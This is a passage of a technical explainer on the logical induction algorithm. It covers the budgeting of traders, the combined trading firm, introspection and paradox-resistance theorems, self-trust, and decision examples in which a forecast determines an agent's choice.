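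The possible loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has yet to set, so Budgeter writes the scaling factor as a formula in those prices. The money left depends only on past prices, so in each world it is a known positive number. The factor is the smallest value, over all the worlds, of

1 / max(1, possible loss / money left).

This modification requires the safe reciprocal from the definition of a trading strategy. The modified strategy uses only permitted operations, so it is still continuous and MarketMaker can find prices for it.

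Budgeter is also the only place where the list of proved sentences affects the prices. When the list refutes a sentence, shares bought in that sentence are a loss in every remaining world, so the traders who bought them have less money to bet with and the traders who sold them have more. The price of a proved sentence rises because the traders who keep betting against it run out of money. The algorithm has no separate rule that sets the price to $1.

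Budgeter values a trader's holdings as a whole, so it does not limit a trade that is certain to make a profit. Suppose a trader buys a share of A for 40 cents and a share of "not A" for 50 cents. The trader spends 90 cents, but one of the two shares pays $1 in every consistent world, so the purchase uses none of the trader's budget.

The check on the past can stop a trader that would have won. The trader from earlier buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, although the proof appears only on day 1,000,001. With a budget of $100, it stops after 200 days, and its shares eventually bring in $200. With a budget of $500,001, it never reaches its limit and goes on to exploit the market. In general, a trader that exploits the market has limited plausible losses, so some whole-number budget exceeds them, and Budgeter leaves the trader unchanged at that budget. Nobody can tell in advance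 which budget is large enough, so the algorithm includes every trader with every budget.

### One firm for all traders

TradingFirm takes the prices before day n and returns a single strategy for day n. To do this it needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial, such as n² + 5. On day n, TradingFirm runs a pair's program for at most as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise the pair makes no trades that day. So every pair behaves as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader is on the list, paired with a polynomial that bounds its running time.

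The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for each budget b and multiplies the copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The third trader's copy with a $5 budget, for instance, trades at 1/256 of its normal size. At normal size a copy could lose at most b dollars, so the scaled-down copy can lose at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. These amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the firm can never lose more than $2, even though it includes infinitely many traders.

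TradingFirm can compute the total order in finite time, even though each trader has infinitely many copies. Only n traders have started by day n. Their strategies' formulas combine prices between 0 and 1 using simple operations, so a program can calculate a whole number C larger than any loss these traders could have had by then. Budgeter changes nothing for a copy whose budget exceeds C, so all such copies of a trader place the same order. For trader k, the weights of these copies add up to 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᶜ, and TradingFirm treats them as a single copy with that weight.

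If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the firm. Suppose the third trader exploits it with a budget of $5. Missing its first two days costs this trader at most a fixed sum, so it still exploits the market. The firm runs the $5 copy of this trader at 1/256 of full size, and can lose at most $2 on all the other copies together. When the $5 copy would be $25,600 ahead at full size, the firm has made $100 from it and is at least $98 ahead overall. The copy's winnings grow without limit, so the firm's do too.

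### The existence theorem

The full algorithm alternates between the firm and the market maker. On day n, TradingFirm uses the earlier prices and the list of proved sentences to produce a strategy. MarketMaker then finds prices for that strategy, and these prices become part of the history for day n + 1. Writing LIAₙ for the prices on day n, after "logical induction algorithm", we have

LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

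On the first day the history is empty.

If an efficient trader exploited these prices, the firm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm never gains more than $1. So no efficient trader exploits the prices, which means they form a logical inductor.

The proof also implies a limit on what each trader can win. The firm's net worth never exceeds $1, and the other copies together lose at most $2, so any single copy contributes at most $3. At full size, the kth trader with budget b can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, which is $768 for the third trader with a budget of $5 and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth trader with a budget of $1. The criterion is satisfied because this limit is finite, but the market may misprice the pattern that the hundredth trader uses for a very long time.

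The firm is not an efficient trader. On day n it has to simulate n programs, and no single polynomial bounds the total time they take, because their time limits include ever faster-growing polynomials. It must also check worlds, whose number can double with each new sentence. The proof still works, because MarketMaker's guarantee covers any trader whose strategy it receives. Efficiency matters only in choosing which traders to list. The firm could not include every computable trader, because no program can list all the traders that produce a strategy every day. Even if it could, some computable trader could exploit any given computable market by computing the day's prices before ordering.

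### Running time

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Suppose the firm's strategy names 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents. There are then more than 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and checking each one can require going through about a million combinations of true and false. An idealised oracle that randomises some of its answers, discussed below, could replace this search, but no ordinary computer has one.

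Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They give no specific running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They expect a trade-off between how long an inductor computes each day and how quickly its prices converge, but leave it to others to work out. Whatever the trade-off is, no inductor can have a computable bound on how long its prices for theorems take to converge.

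"Logical Induction" suggests testing a practical version by choosing a limited domain and a small set of very fast traders, then finding nearly stable prices with an approximate method such as gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. Whether such a program would learn useful logical patterns was an open question in 2016.

The algorithm also can't prioritize a particular question. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture can't make the market spend more time on related sentences. Similarly, the market will eventually price the sentences relevant to an agent's decision tomorrow well, but the agent can't make it work on them first. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that allocates computing time and uses a partly trained inductor to guide it, though they call these ideas speculative.

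The three subroutines work the same way whatever the sentences are about. If we number the basic sentences, the deductive process supplies only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The numbers could also stand for the bits of a webcam image, and the market would then learn to predict the image. If some numbers stood for bits and others for arithmetical sentences, one market would deal with both empirical and logical uncertainty. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, also holds that the principles apply far beyond logical sentences.

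### Who starts rich

The weights 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ work like starting wealth and are largely arbitrary. The proof requires that every copy has a positive weight, that the firm's total possible loss is finite, and that a program can compute the combined order. We could list the traders in another order, or give the thousandth trader more weight than the first, and still get a logical inductor.

The choice affects the prices. In the earlier example, one trader valued a sentence at 80 cents, the other at 40 cents, and the second traded three times as heavily, so the price was 50 cents. If we give the triple weight to the first trader instead, the combined order is 3 × (0.8 − p) + (0.4 − p), and the price is 70 cents.

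This difference disappears in the limit for sentences that the deductive process proves or refutes, but the criterion fixes no particular limiting price for the others, so two inductors may disagree about them forever. An agent's forecast on any given day can also depend on which traders started rich. A rich enough trader can even spoil a decision, as we will see when we discuss acts the agent never takes.

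### Every logical inductor as a market

Some logical inductors could work quite differently from those the algorithm produces. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a short argument that we can represent every logical inductor as a market containing all the efficient traders and one additional trader. It is one of several posts that participants in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute summer programme wrote in a single day (Pace, 2019, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*).

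If a trader T cannot exploit a sequence of prices, those prices clear a market in which T has a budget and a second trader, M, always places the opposite order. When T buys two shares, M sells two, so their orders cancel.

So far this would work for any prices, including very bad ones. The prices matter once there are budgets, because M loses whatever T gains. If T could exploit the prices, M would eventually go bankrupt, whatever its budget. Since T can't, its winnings have an upper limit, and M can keep trading for ever with a budget above that limit.

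To include all efficient traders, Wentworth lets M take the opposite side of their combined order, and says that this works as long as their total budget is finite. But a finite budget only limits what the traders can lose, and M has to cover what they win. Their winnings can add up to infinity even if each trader wins a finite amount. We can repair the argument by choosing each trader's starting wealth to suit the given prices. If the kth trader starts with so little that it never wins more than 2⁻ᵏ dollars at those prices, M never loses more than $1. There may be no program that computes these starting amounts, but the result only requires them to exist.

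The representation is also limited because M's orders cancel the others at neighbouring prices too, so the market is compatible with the given prices but does not determine them uniquely. A reader points out in a comment under the post that the 2016 algorithm has no trader on the other side of the firm. In that algorithm, the market maker absorbs whatever remains, as it did when it supplied the third share at $1.

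Wentworth shows that every logical inductor has the same prices as some market, but does not claim that the inductor has to run by simulating one. Two logical inductors over the same deductive process can therefore differ only in how much wealth the efficient traders start with and what the additional trader does.

### Markets without classical logic

Budgeter computes the value of a trader's holdings only in worlds where exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so the algorithm assumes classical logic. Given that assumption, we should expect the prices of A and "not A" to end up adding to $1, and the result therefore gives us no independent reason to accept classical logic or classical probability.

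*Market Logic II*, the second of two blog posts, explores a market that does not start with a logic. Its goods can be anything with a price between zero and $1. It proposes specifying a "very helpful" market maker, who makes a broad variety of risk-free exchanges, and reading the logic off these exchanges. For example, the market maker can safely give a share of "A and B" for a share of A, since A pays whenever "A and B" pays. This exchange corresponds to the inference from "A and B" to A.

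A dollar corresponds to a sentence that is certainly true, because no good can be worth more than a dollar. Negation corresponds to selling a good short, which means promising to deliver it later. The seller must set aside $1 to cover the promise, and if the good's price is p, the dollar minus the good is worth 1 − p.

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has developed an unpublished version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In his version, the prices of A and "not A" need not add up to $1. Conditioning on "A or not A" restores the ordinary probabilities. The market in the blog posts still lacks a complete definition and a computable algorithm.

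## How the market prices statements about its own prices

The algorithm that sets the prices is a program, and sentences of arithmetic can describe what a program outputs. The market can therefore price the sentence "The price of Goldbach's conjecture on day 500 is above 70 cents" every day, including day 500. The deductive process will eventually prove or refute this sentence, because running the algorithm through day 500 reveals the price.

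On day 500, the market maker can't look up the answer because it is still searching for that day's prices. It treats this sentence like any other and looks only for prices at which the combined order gains almost nothing. If the prices of such sentences become accurate, it is because some trader would otherwise keep profiting from their errors forever.

### How a sentence can refer to its own price

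Every sentence has a number code, so one sentence can refer to another by its code. A sentence can't simply contain its own code, because writing the code into the sentence would change the sentence and therefore its code. Gödel's diagonal lemma avoids this by describing how to build the sentence. Consider this formula, which has a blank called x:

"Writing the number x into the blank of the formula with code x produces a sentence whose price is below 50 cents on day n."

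This formula has a code too, say 4,711. If we write 4,711 into its blank, we get a sentence about the result of writing 4,711 into the blank of formula 4,711. That result is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, and Peano arithmetic can prove this equivalence. The sentence is also short, so a program can write one for each day in polynomial time.

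### Introspection

Most sentences about prices are not paradoxical. Let φ be a sentence about a digit of pi, and suppose its price on day n is 85 cents. The sentence "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents" is then true, and we would like its own price that day to be close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee this in the long run for a whole sequence of such sentences, but not for a particular φ on a particular day, because the market's prices may not yet reflect how the two sentences are related.

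Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can list in polynomial time. For each day, choose a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ, which may depend on the prices through the kind of formula that traders use. Also choose margins δₙ that shrink to zero and that a program can list in polynomial time. Let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between aₙ and bₙ". The introspection theorem states that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that for every n:

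- if the price of φₙ on day n is above aₙ + δₙ and below bₙ − δₙ, the price of ψₙ on day n is above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ on day n is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, the price of ψₙ on day n is below εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 80 cents and the margin is 1 cent. If φₙ costs 70 cents, ψₙ must cost nearly $1, and if φₙ costs 50 cents, ψₙ must cost almost nothing. If φₙ costs 60.5 cents, the theorem allows any price for ψₙ.

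The margins are needed because traders' orders must change continuously with prices. A trader can buy ψₙ when the price of φₙ is in the range. Its order can't jump from nothing to a whole share at 60 cents, but it can rise steadily from nothing at 60 cents to a whole share at 61. ψₙ is true whenever this trader buys it. As in provability induction, the trader would keep profiting if the price of ψₙ were well below $1 on infinitely many days when the price of φₙ was well inside the range. Similarly, a trader could profit by selling ψₙ when the price of φₙ is well outside the range.

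The theorem gives no bound on how quickly the errors shrink. They could be larger than 1 for the first million days, in which case the two conditions would not constrain the prices on those days. So we can't conclude from the theorem that the market's prices for sentences about its own prices are accurate on any particular day.

The theorem also applies to its own result. If a program can list the sentences ψₙ, the market also learns to price sentences about the price of ψₙ, with new errors at each level. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Jaakko Hintikka (1962) with the idea that someone who knows something should know that she knows it. They are unsure whether this is always desirable, because it is unclear where the repetition should stop.

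### A sentence that contradicts its own price

Let p be a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. χₙ always has a truth value, because its price on day n is a definite number that either is or is not below p. By contrast, the classic liar sentence, "this sentence is false", can be neither true nor false without contradiction. The difficulty with χₙ is choosing its price, since any price below p makes it true and any other price makes it false.

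The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call paradox resistance states that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

To see why, suppose the price of χₙ on day n were at least 5 cents below p infinitely often. χₙ would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1, and repeat on the next such day, gaining more than 1 − p dollars each time. If instead the price were at least 5 cents above p infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days. A trader could then sell a share each time and never have to pay out, gaining more than p dollars per share.

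On day n, both traders can satisfy the continuity rule by ordering nothing at p and gradually increasing the order to a whole share as the price moves 1/n dollars away. From day 20 onwards, each trades a whole share whenever the price is at least 5 cents off in its direction. Neither has more than one unsettled share at a time, so neither can lose more than $1. Either trader would exploit the market if 5-cent gaps in its direction kept recurring, so such gaps can occur on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any gap, however small.

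### What happens at 80 cents

Let p be 0.8. As with the 50-cent sentence earlier, buyers win at every price below p, and sellers win at p and above. At 79 cents, χₙ is true, so a buyer gains 21 cents a share. At 80 cents, χₙ is false because its price is not below p, so a seller gains 80 cents a share.

Suppose that on day n one trader orders n × (0.8 − q) shares of χₙ at price q, buying or selling at most one share. On day 100 it buys one share at 79 cents and sells one at 81. Another trader buys half a share at any price. Their orders cancel when q = 0.8 + 1/(2n), which is 85 cents on day 10, 80.5 cents on day 100 and 80.05 cents on day 1,000. The price gets closer to 80 cents because the first trader's order responds more strongly to price each day, while the second trader's order stays the same size.

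On all these days the price is above 80 cents, so the sentence is false. Suppose a third trader notices this and offers to sell a whole share at any price. Its order lowers the price at which the orders cancel to q = 0.8 − 1/(2n), which is 79.5 cents on day 100. Because this is below 80 cents, the sentence is now true, and the third trader loses 20.5 cents.

If the third trader sold only a tenth of a share, the price would stay above 80 cents and the third trader would win. This can't continue forever in the algorithm's market, because the stubborn trader loses about 40 cents a day and Budgeter stops it when its budget runs out. More generally, if the price stayed on one side of 80 cents in a pattern that an efficient trader could use, that trader would exploit the market.

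A share bought for almost exactly 80 cents gains about 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses about 80 cents if it is false. A buyer breaks even if the sentence is true 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80. So to efficient traders, the price must look 80% likely to be below 80 cents. Traders would buy and push the price up if this seemed more likely, or sell and push it down if it seemed less likely. Recurring unbiasedness implies that the share of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, though it may move away in between.

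The algorithm fixes the price, so it isn't random, but an efficient trader can't compute it in advance precisely enough to tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. The trader's formula can use the day's price, but it can't switch from buying to selling exactly at 80 cents, because its trades must vary continuously with the price. Garrabrant and colleagues note that after day n, anyone with enough computing power to calculate the price precisely can easily tell which side it fell on.

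"Logical Induction" compares a market pricing a statement about its own price to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at exactly 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become nearly certain that the claim is true, you have reason to think it false, and if you become fairly confident that it is false, you have reason to think it true. Your confidence moves up and down until it is so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

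### The price on day n and the eventual price

The limit in this theorem is taken over a sequence of prices, each for a different sentence on a different day. In the spreadsheet from earlier, each row stands for a sentence and each column for a day. Paradox resistance concerns the cells on the diagonal, which contain the price of χ₁ on day 1, the price of χ₂ on day 2, and so on. These prices tend to 80 cents. The price of any single sentence, read along its row, tends to $1 or zero instead, because the deductive process eventually proves or refutes the sentence.

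Some made-up prices show the difference:

| Sentence | Price on its own day | Truth | Eventual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ₁₀₀ | 80.5 cents | false | $0 |
| χ₁,₀₀₀ | 79.95 cents | true | $1 |
| χ₁₀,₀₀₀ | 80.005 cents | false | $0 |

None of these sentences has an eventual price of 80 cents. But an agent that has to act on day n can only use the prices available on day n.

### Expected values of computed quantities

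Prices can themselves be uncertain, so we also need a way to estimate numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number. The number could be the output of a slow program or the price of a sentence on some future day. It could also be 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 if there aren't, provided that the theory can settle the question. For simplicity, they consider only numbers between 0 and 1.

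A simple way to compute the expected value of a number X between 0 and 1 is to divide the interval into small pieces, multiply the lower end of each piece by the probability that X lies in it, and add up the results. This can give an answer above 1 if the market's prices don't yet reflect that X can lie in only one piece. For example, if "X is between 0.5 and 0.75" and "X is between 0.75 and 1" are both priced at 90 cents, the sum is at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125.

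They therefore use prices of sentences of the form "X is greater than i/k". The expected value of X on day n with precision k is

[Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/k) + … + Pₙ(X > (k − 1)/k)] / k.

With k = 4, suppose the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.5" and "X > 0.75" are $1, 90 cents, 50 cents and 20 cents. The expected value is then 2.6/4 = 0.65. This definition always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it can be slightly too high. If X is 0.6, for example, the correct prices are $1, $1, $1 and $0, and the formula gives 0.75. The excess is always less than 1/k, and Garrabrant and colleagues set k = n on day n so that it disappears over time. Eₙ(X) is the expected value on day n, calculated with k = n.

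Expected values defined in this way behave much as they do in ordinary probability theory. For each variable X, Eₙ(X) converges as n grows. For sequences that a program can list in polynomial time, the expected value of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expected values. If a variable is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the variable's expected value approaches the sentence's price.

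This also gives introspection without bounds or margins. For any efficient list of sentences φₙ, the difference between the day-n price of φₙ and the day-n expected value of that price tends to zero as n grows. For χₙ with p = 0.8, the price and its expected value both tend to 0.8.

### Forecasts of future prices

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow's evidence will raise her probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer to 90%, and a 50% chance that it will lower it to 30%. By the laws of probability, her probability today must be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. If she were sure that tomorrow's evidence would raise her probability to 90%, it should already be 90% today.

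A logical inductor has a similar property, although its prices also change when it has had more time to compute. Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ, that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). The theorem of no expected net update states that, for any efficient list of sentences φₙ,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)) → 0.

A sentence's price today approaches today's expected value of its later price. If a sentence cost 60 cents today and would predictably cost 90 cents tomorrow, a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow.

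The theorem only rules out changes whose direction is foreseeable, so the price can still change a great deal. Suppose a sentence about a very distant digit of pi costs 10 cents today, and its price will be either $1 or $0 by some later day. If the chance of $1 is 10%, the expected later price is 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0 = 10 cents, the same as today's price.

The price of the paradoxical sentence χₙ₊₁₀₀ on day n, a hundred days before its own day, also tends to 80 cents as n grows. This is because the price on day n has to match the expected value of the price on day n + 100, which tends to 80 cents.

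### Self-trust

A reasoner should also trust her later judgement when she has had more time to think. If she learned that she would be at least 95% sure of a statement next year, she would have a good reason to be at least 95% sure of it now, even if it currently seems unlikely. In rough notation, with "now" for day n and "later" for day f(n), this condition is

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose the market prices φ at 30 cents today, and prices "φ will cost more than 95 cents on day f(n)" at 20 cents. Self-trust then requires today's price for the conjunction of these two sentences to be at least about 0.95 × 20 = 19 cents. The market can therefore price φ low today and still price it at about 95 cents or more conditional on a high later price.

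However, this version has a sharp threshold, which causes trouble with paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. Sharp self-trust would require φₙ to have a probability of at least 50%, given that its price on day f(n) is 50 cents or more. But φₙ is false by definition in that case, so "φₙ is true and will cost at least 50 cents on day f(n)" is refutable for every n, and the price of this combined statement on day n tends to zero. The condition has a probability of about 50%, so sharp self-trust would require the combined statement to cost at least about 0.5 × 50 = 25 cents.

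The actual theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a weight w, which is 0 if the later price is p or less and rises linearly to 1 as the later price goes from p to p + δₙ. Let t be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that on day n, the expected value of t × w is at least p times the expected value of w, apart from an error that tends to zero.

This also works for the paradoxical sentence. With p = 0.5 and δₙ = 0.01, a later price of 50.001 cents has a weight of only 0.001. The later price will be so close to 50 cents that the expected value of w is almost zero, and so are both sides of the inequality. If we lower p to 0.49 and δₙ to 0.005, the weight reaches 1 at 49.5 cents, so it is 1 both just below and just above 50 cents. The expected value of t × w is then about 0.5, which is more than the required 0.49.

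Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result by comparing two conditional probabilities. Today's probability that this sentence is true is very low given that its later price will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 given that its later price will be extremely close to 0.5. A logical inductor can therefore rely on its later prices in general and still correct them when an exact later price would reveal the answer.

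The market can have self-trust in this sense without having proved that its reasoning is sound. Gödel showed that a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's price on day n for "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" tends to $1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

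### The 2013 reflection principle

Three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied the same problem for ideal probabilities that don't change over time. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. An expressive language can't contain a formula that picks out its own true sentences, because one could then write a liar sentence. Logicians usually respond by discussing the truth of one language in another, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false, which leaves many sentences of interest without truth values along with the paradoxes. The four researchers showed that a language can instead contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

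They were motivated by programs that rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) explains that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. If a program requires a proof of soundness before it adopts a successor, each successor may have to use a weaker system than its predecessor.

Suppose a function P assigns coherent probabilities to all sentences in a language that includes a symbol for P. The blog post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* begins with a requirement meant to ensure that the symbol describes P correctly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, P(φ) should lie strictly between a and b if and only if P gives probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of φ is strictly between a and b".

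No coherent P can satisfy this requirement. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 1, so that G is equivalent to the sentence "the probability of G is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, then P must give that sentence probability 1, so P(G) is also 1. If P(G) is 1, then P gives that sentence probability 1, and the converse requirement implies that P(G) is below 1.

The reflection principle that the researchers adopted keeps only one direction:

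if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A version of the converse follows, with "at most" in place of "less than". If P gives any positive probability to "the probability of φ is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) is at least a and at most b. So P can be accurate about its own values to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

Let G be true exactly when its own probability is below 30%. If P(G) were above 30%, P would be certain of this and so would give G probability 0. If P(G) were below 30%, P would be certain of that and would give G probability 1. So P(G) must be exactly 30%. This causes no contradiction, because the principle makes P certain only that the value lies in every open interval around 30%. P can still be uncertain which side of 30% the value is on. Yudkowsky describes such a reasoner as assigning about a 30% chance to the value being "a tiny bit under" 30%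 and a 70% chance to its being a tiny bit over. The market's prices behave in much the same way around 80 cents.

The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. For each coherent P, there is a list of all the true statements of the form "the probability of φ is strictly between a and b", where the probabilities are those given by P. The map sends P to the set of all coherent probability functions that give every statement on this list probability 1. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to its own set, and this P describes itself correctly. But the proof does not show how to compute it.

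This P satisfies the reflection principle, but it can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does so for every sentence, because that would lead to a contradiction. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that P can't even assign positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies an inner version of the reflection principle.

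Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) takes a different approach, in which a self-referential sentence may have only a range of possible probabilities rather than an exact probability. The paper states introspection using a separate symbol for truth, because the simplest statement leads to contradictions.

### What logical induction adds

No program computes coherent probabilities that give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1, so no program can compute a P of the 2013 kind for that theory. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, explains why. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities to any desired precision. For each sentence, we could run the program until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. If it ruled out 0, the sentence could not be refutable, and if it ruled out 1, the sentence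 could not be provable. We could then sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do.

The post instead constructs probabilities that a program could compute if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The program first searches for a proof that its probabilities can't follow some particular finite pattern. If it finds one, it follows that pattern. A consistent theory therefore can't rule out any finite pattern, so probabilities that describe themselves correctly remain possible. But the theory can prove very little about them, which, the post notes, weakens their main potential use for agents.

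A logical inductor needs no oracle because its prices don't have to be coherent on any particular day. A sentence priced at 3 cents today may still be a theorem, since the market may correct the price later. Peano arithmetic can also prove what each day's price was, because the algorithm computes it in a finite number of steps.

This lets the market learn from paradoxical sentences, whereas in the 2013 construction the probability of G stays at 30%. The deductive process eventually settles each χₙ, and traders who bought or sold it gain or lose money, which changes how much they can bet on later sentences of the same kind.

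## Why a self-defeating choice ends in apparent randomness

An agent can use a logical inductor by calculating each act's expected utility from the day's prices and taking the better act. The blog post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* sets up the choice between a $5 and a $10 bill this way. The act then depends only on the prices, so a sentence about the act is also a sentence about prices. If the payoffs depend on the price of that same sentence, it can become one of the paradoxical sentences.

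Suppose the agent's program contains a formula for each act's payoff. The agent then doesn't have to learn the payoffs from experience, which is difficult for acts it never takes.

### When one act is clearly better

If the payoffs are simply $5 and $10, the agent takes the $10 bill every day. Provability induction then implies that the price of "the agent takes the $10 on day n" tends to $1. If the price kept returning to 30 cents, a trader could buy at that price and gain 70 cents a share each time.

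The trader needs to detect the pattern in the acts, but not the reason for it. If the two payoffs swapped every day, a trader could buy on even days and sell on odd ones. The price would approach $1 on even days and $0 on odd ones.

One act can be clearly better even when the payoffs depend on the forecast. In another example from *Two Major Obstacles*, a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent pays a large reward if it expects the agent to take the $5. If p is the price of "the agent takes the $5" and the reward is 100p dollars, the agent gets 5 + 100p dollars by taking the $5 bill and 10 + 100p dollars by taking the $10 bill. Taking the $10 bill is worth $5 more at every price, so the agent takes it. As traders learn this, p falls towards zero, and so does the reward. The post compares the example to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about a reward that depends on a prediction of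 one's choice.

### The order of events on day n

The market maker first sets the day's prices from the traders' formulas, which also determines how many shares each trader buys. The agent then reads the prices and acts. The shares pay out later, when the deductive process lists a proof of what the agent did. *Two Major Obstacles* assumes that this proof arrives in time for day n + 1, or else considers only a selection of days for which the proofs arrive in time.

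So no trader sees the act before betting on it. A trader may know the agent's rule, and the trader's formula can use the same price that the agent is about to read. But the trader can't calculate that price beforehand, and it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at some price. These restrictions don't hurt a trader betting on an agent that always takes the $10, but they matter a great deal when the act depends on a small difference in price.

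Traders learn the agent's rule, so the rule affects the price, p. But today's price is already fixed when the agent chooses, so today's act cannot change it. The agent therefore treats p as given and looks for the best response to it.

### A guard who reads the forecast

Suppose an agent goes to one of two boxes each day. The left box holds $4 and the right box holds $1. A guard reads the price p of the sentence "the agent goes left on day n", then watches the left box with probability p and the right box with probability 1 − p. The agent gets the money only if the guard is at the other box, so going left has an expected value of 4(1 − p) dollars and going right has an expected value of p dollars.

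The agent goes left if that is worth more, and otherwise goes right. Since 4(1 − p) is greater than p exactly when p is below 0.8, every forecast undermines itself:

| Price of "goes left" | Value of left | Value of right | Act | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $2.80 | $0.30 | left | buyers, 70 cents a share |
| 79 cents | $0.84 | $0.79 | left | buyers, 21 cents a share |
| 80 cents | $0.80 | $0.80 | right | sellers, 80 cents a share |
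| 81 cents | $0.76 | $0.81 | right | sellers, 81 cents a share |

"The agent goes left on day n" is therefore true exactly when the price of that sentence on day n is below 80 cents. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each day from the agent's code. The code has to refer to a sentence about the agent's own output, which is possible by the same kind of self-reference that lets a sentence refer to its own price. A program can also generate these sentences quickly, one for each day. They are the paradoxical sentences of the previous section with a threshold of 0.8, so the price tends to 80 cents by the paradox resistance theorem. At that price each box is worth 80 cents, so the agent is almost indifferent between them.

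Scott Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem for sentences and don't mention boxes or guards. Garrabrant applies the idea to algorithms in a short talk, *What Would I Do*. One of his algorithms goes left if the probability it assigns to going left is less than P, and otherwise goes right. He concludes that it can only work by going left with probability P. The boxes give an agent a reason to follow such a rule, and the rest of the argument follows from the theorem.

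Garrabrant also suggests using this result when an algorithm needs a random choice but has no source of randomness. The algorithm can try to predict what it will do and then do the opposite.

### Other payoffs

Let the left box contain a dollars and the right box b dollars, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Going left is worth a(1 − p) and going right is worth bp. The two are equal at

p* = a / (a + b),

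and the agent goes left exactly when the price is below p*. So the price tends to p*, and at that price each box is worth ab/(a + b) dollars. With equal boxes, p* is one half. If the left box contains $9 and the right one $1, p* is 0.9 and each box is worth 90 cents. However much money goes into the left box, the value at p* never reaches $1, because the guard comes to watch the left box almost all the time.

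A forecast can lower the value of an act without making the act unpredictable. Suppose the agent also gets a $2 tip for going left, whether or not the guard is there. Left is now worth 2 + 4(1 − p) dollars, which is at least $2 at any price, while right is worth at most $1. The agent always goes left, the price tends to $1, and the guard is nearly always at the left box. The act becomes hard to predict only if the forecast can change which act is better, and only if a higher price makes the act less attractive. If a higher price made the act more attractive, several forecasts could each come true, which is a different problem.

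### How often the agent goes left

The price converges to 80 cents, but the share of days on which the agent has gone left only has to keep returning close to 80%. Garrabrant points out in a comment under his talk that the agent may go left many times in a row.

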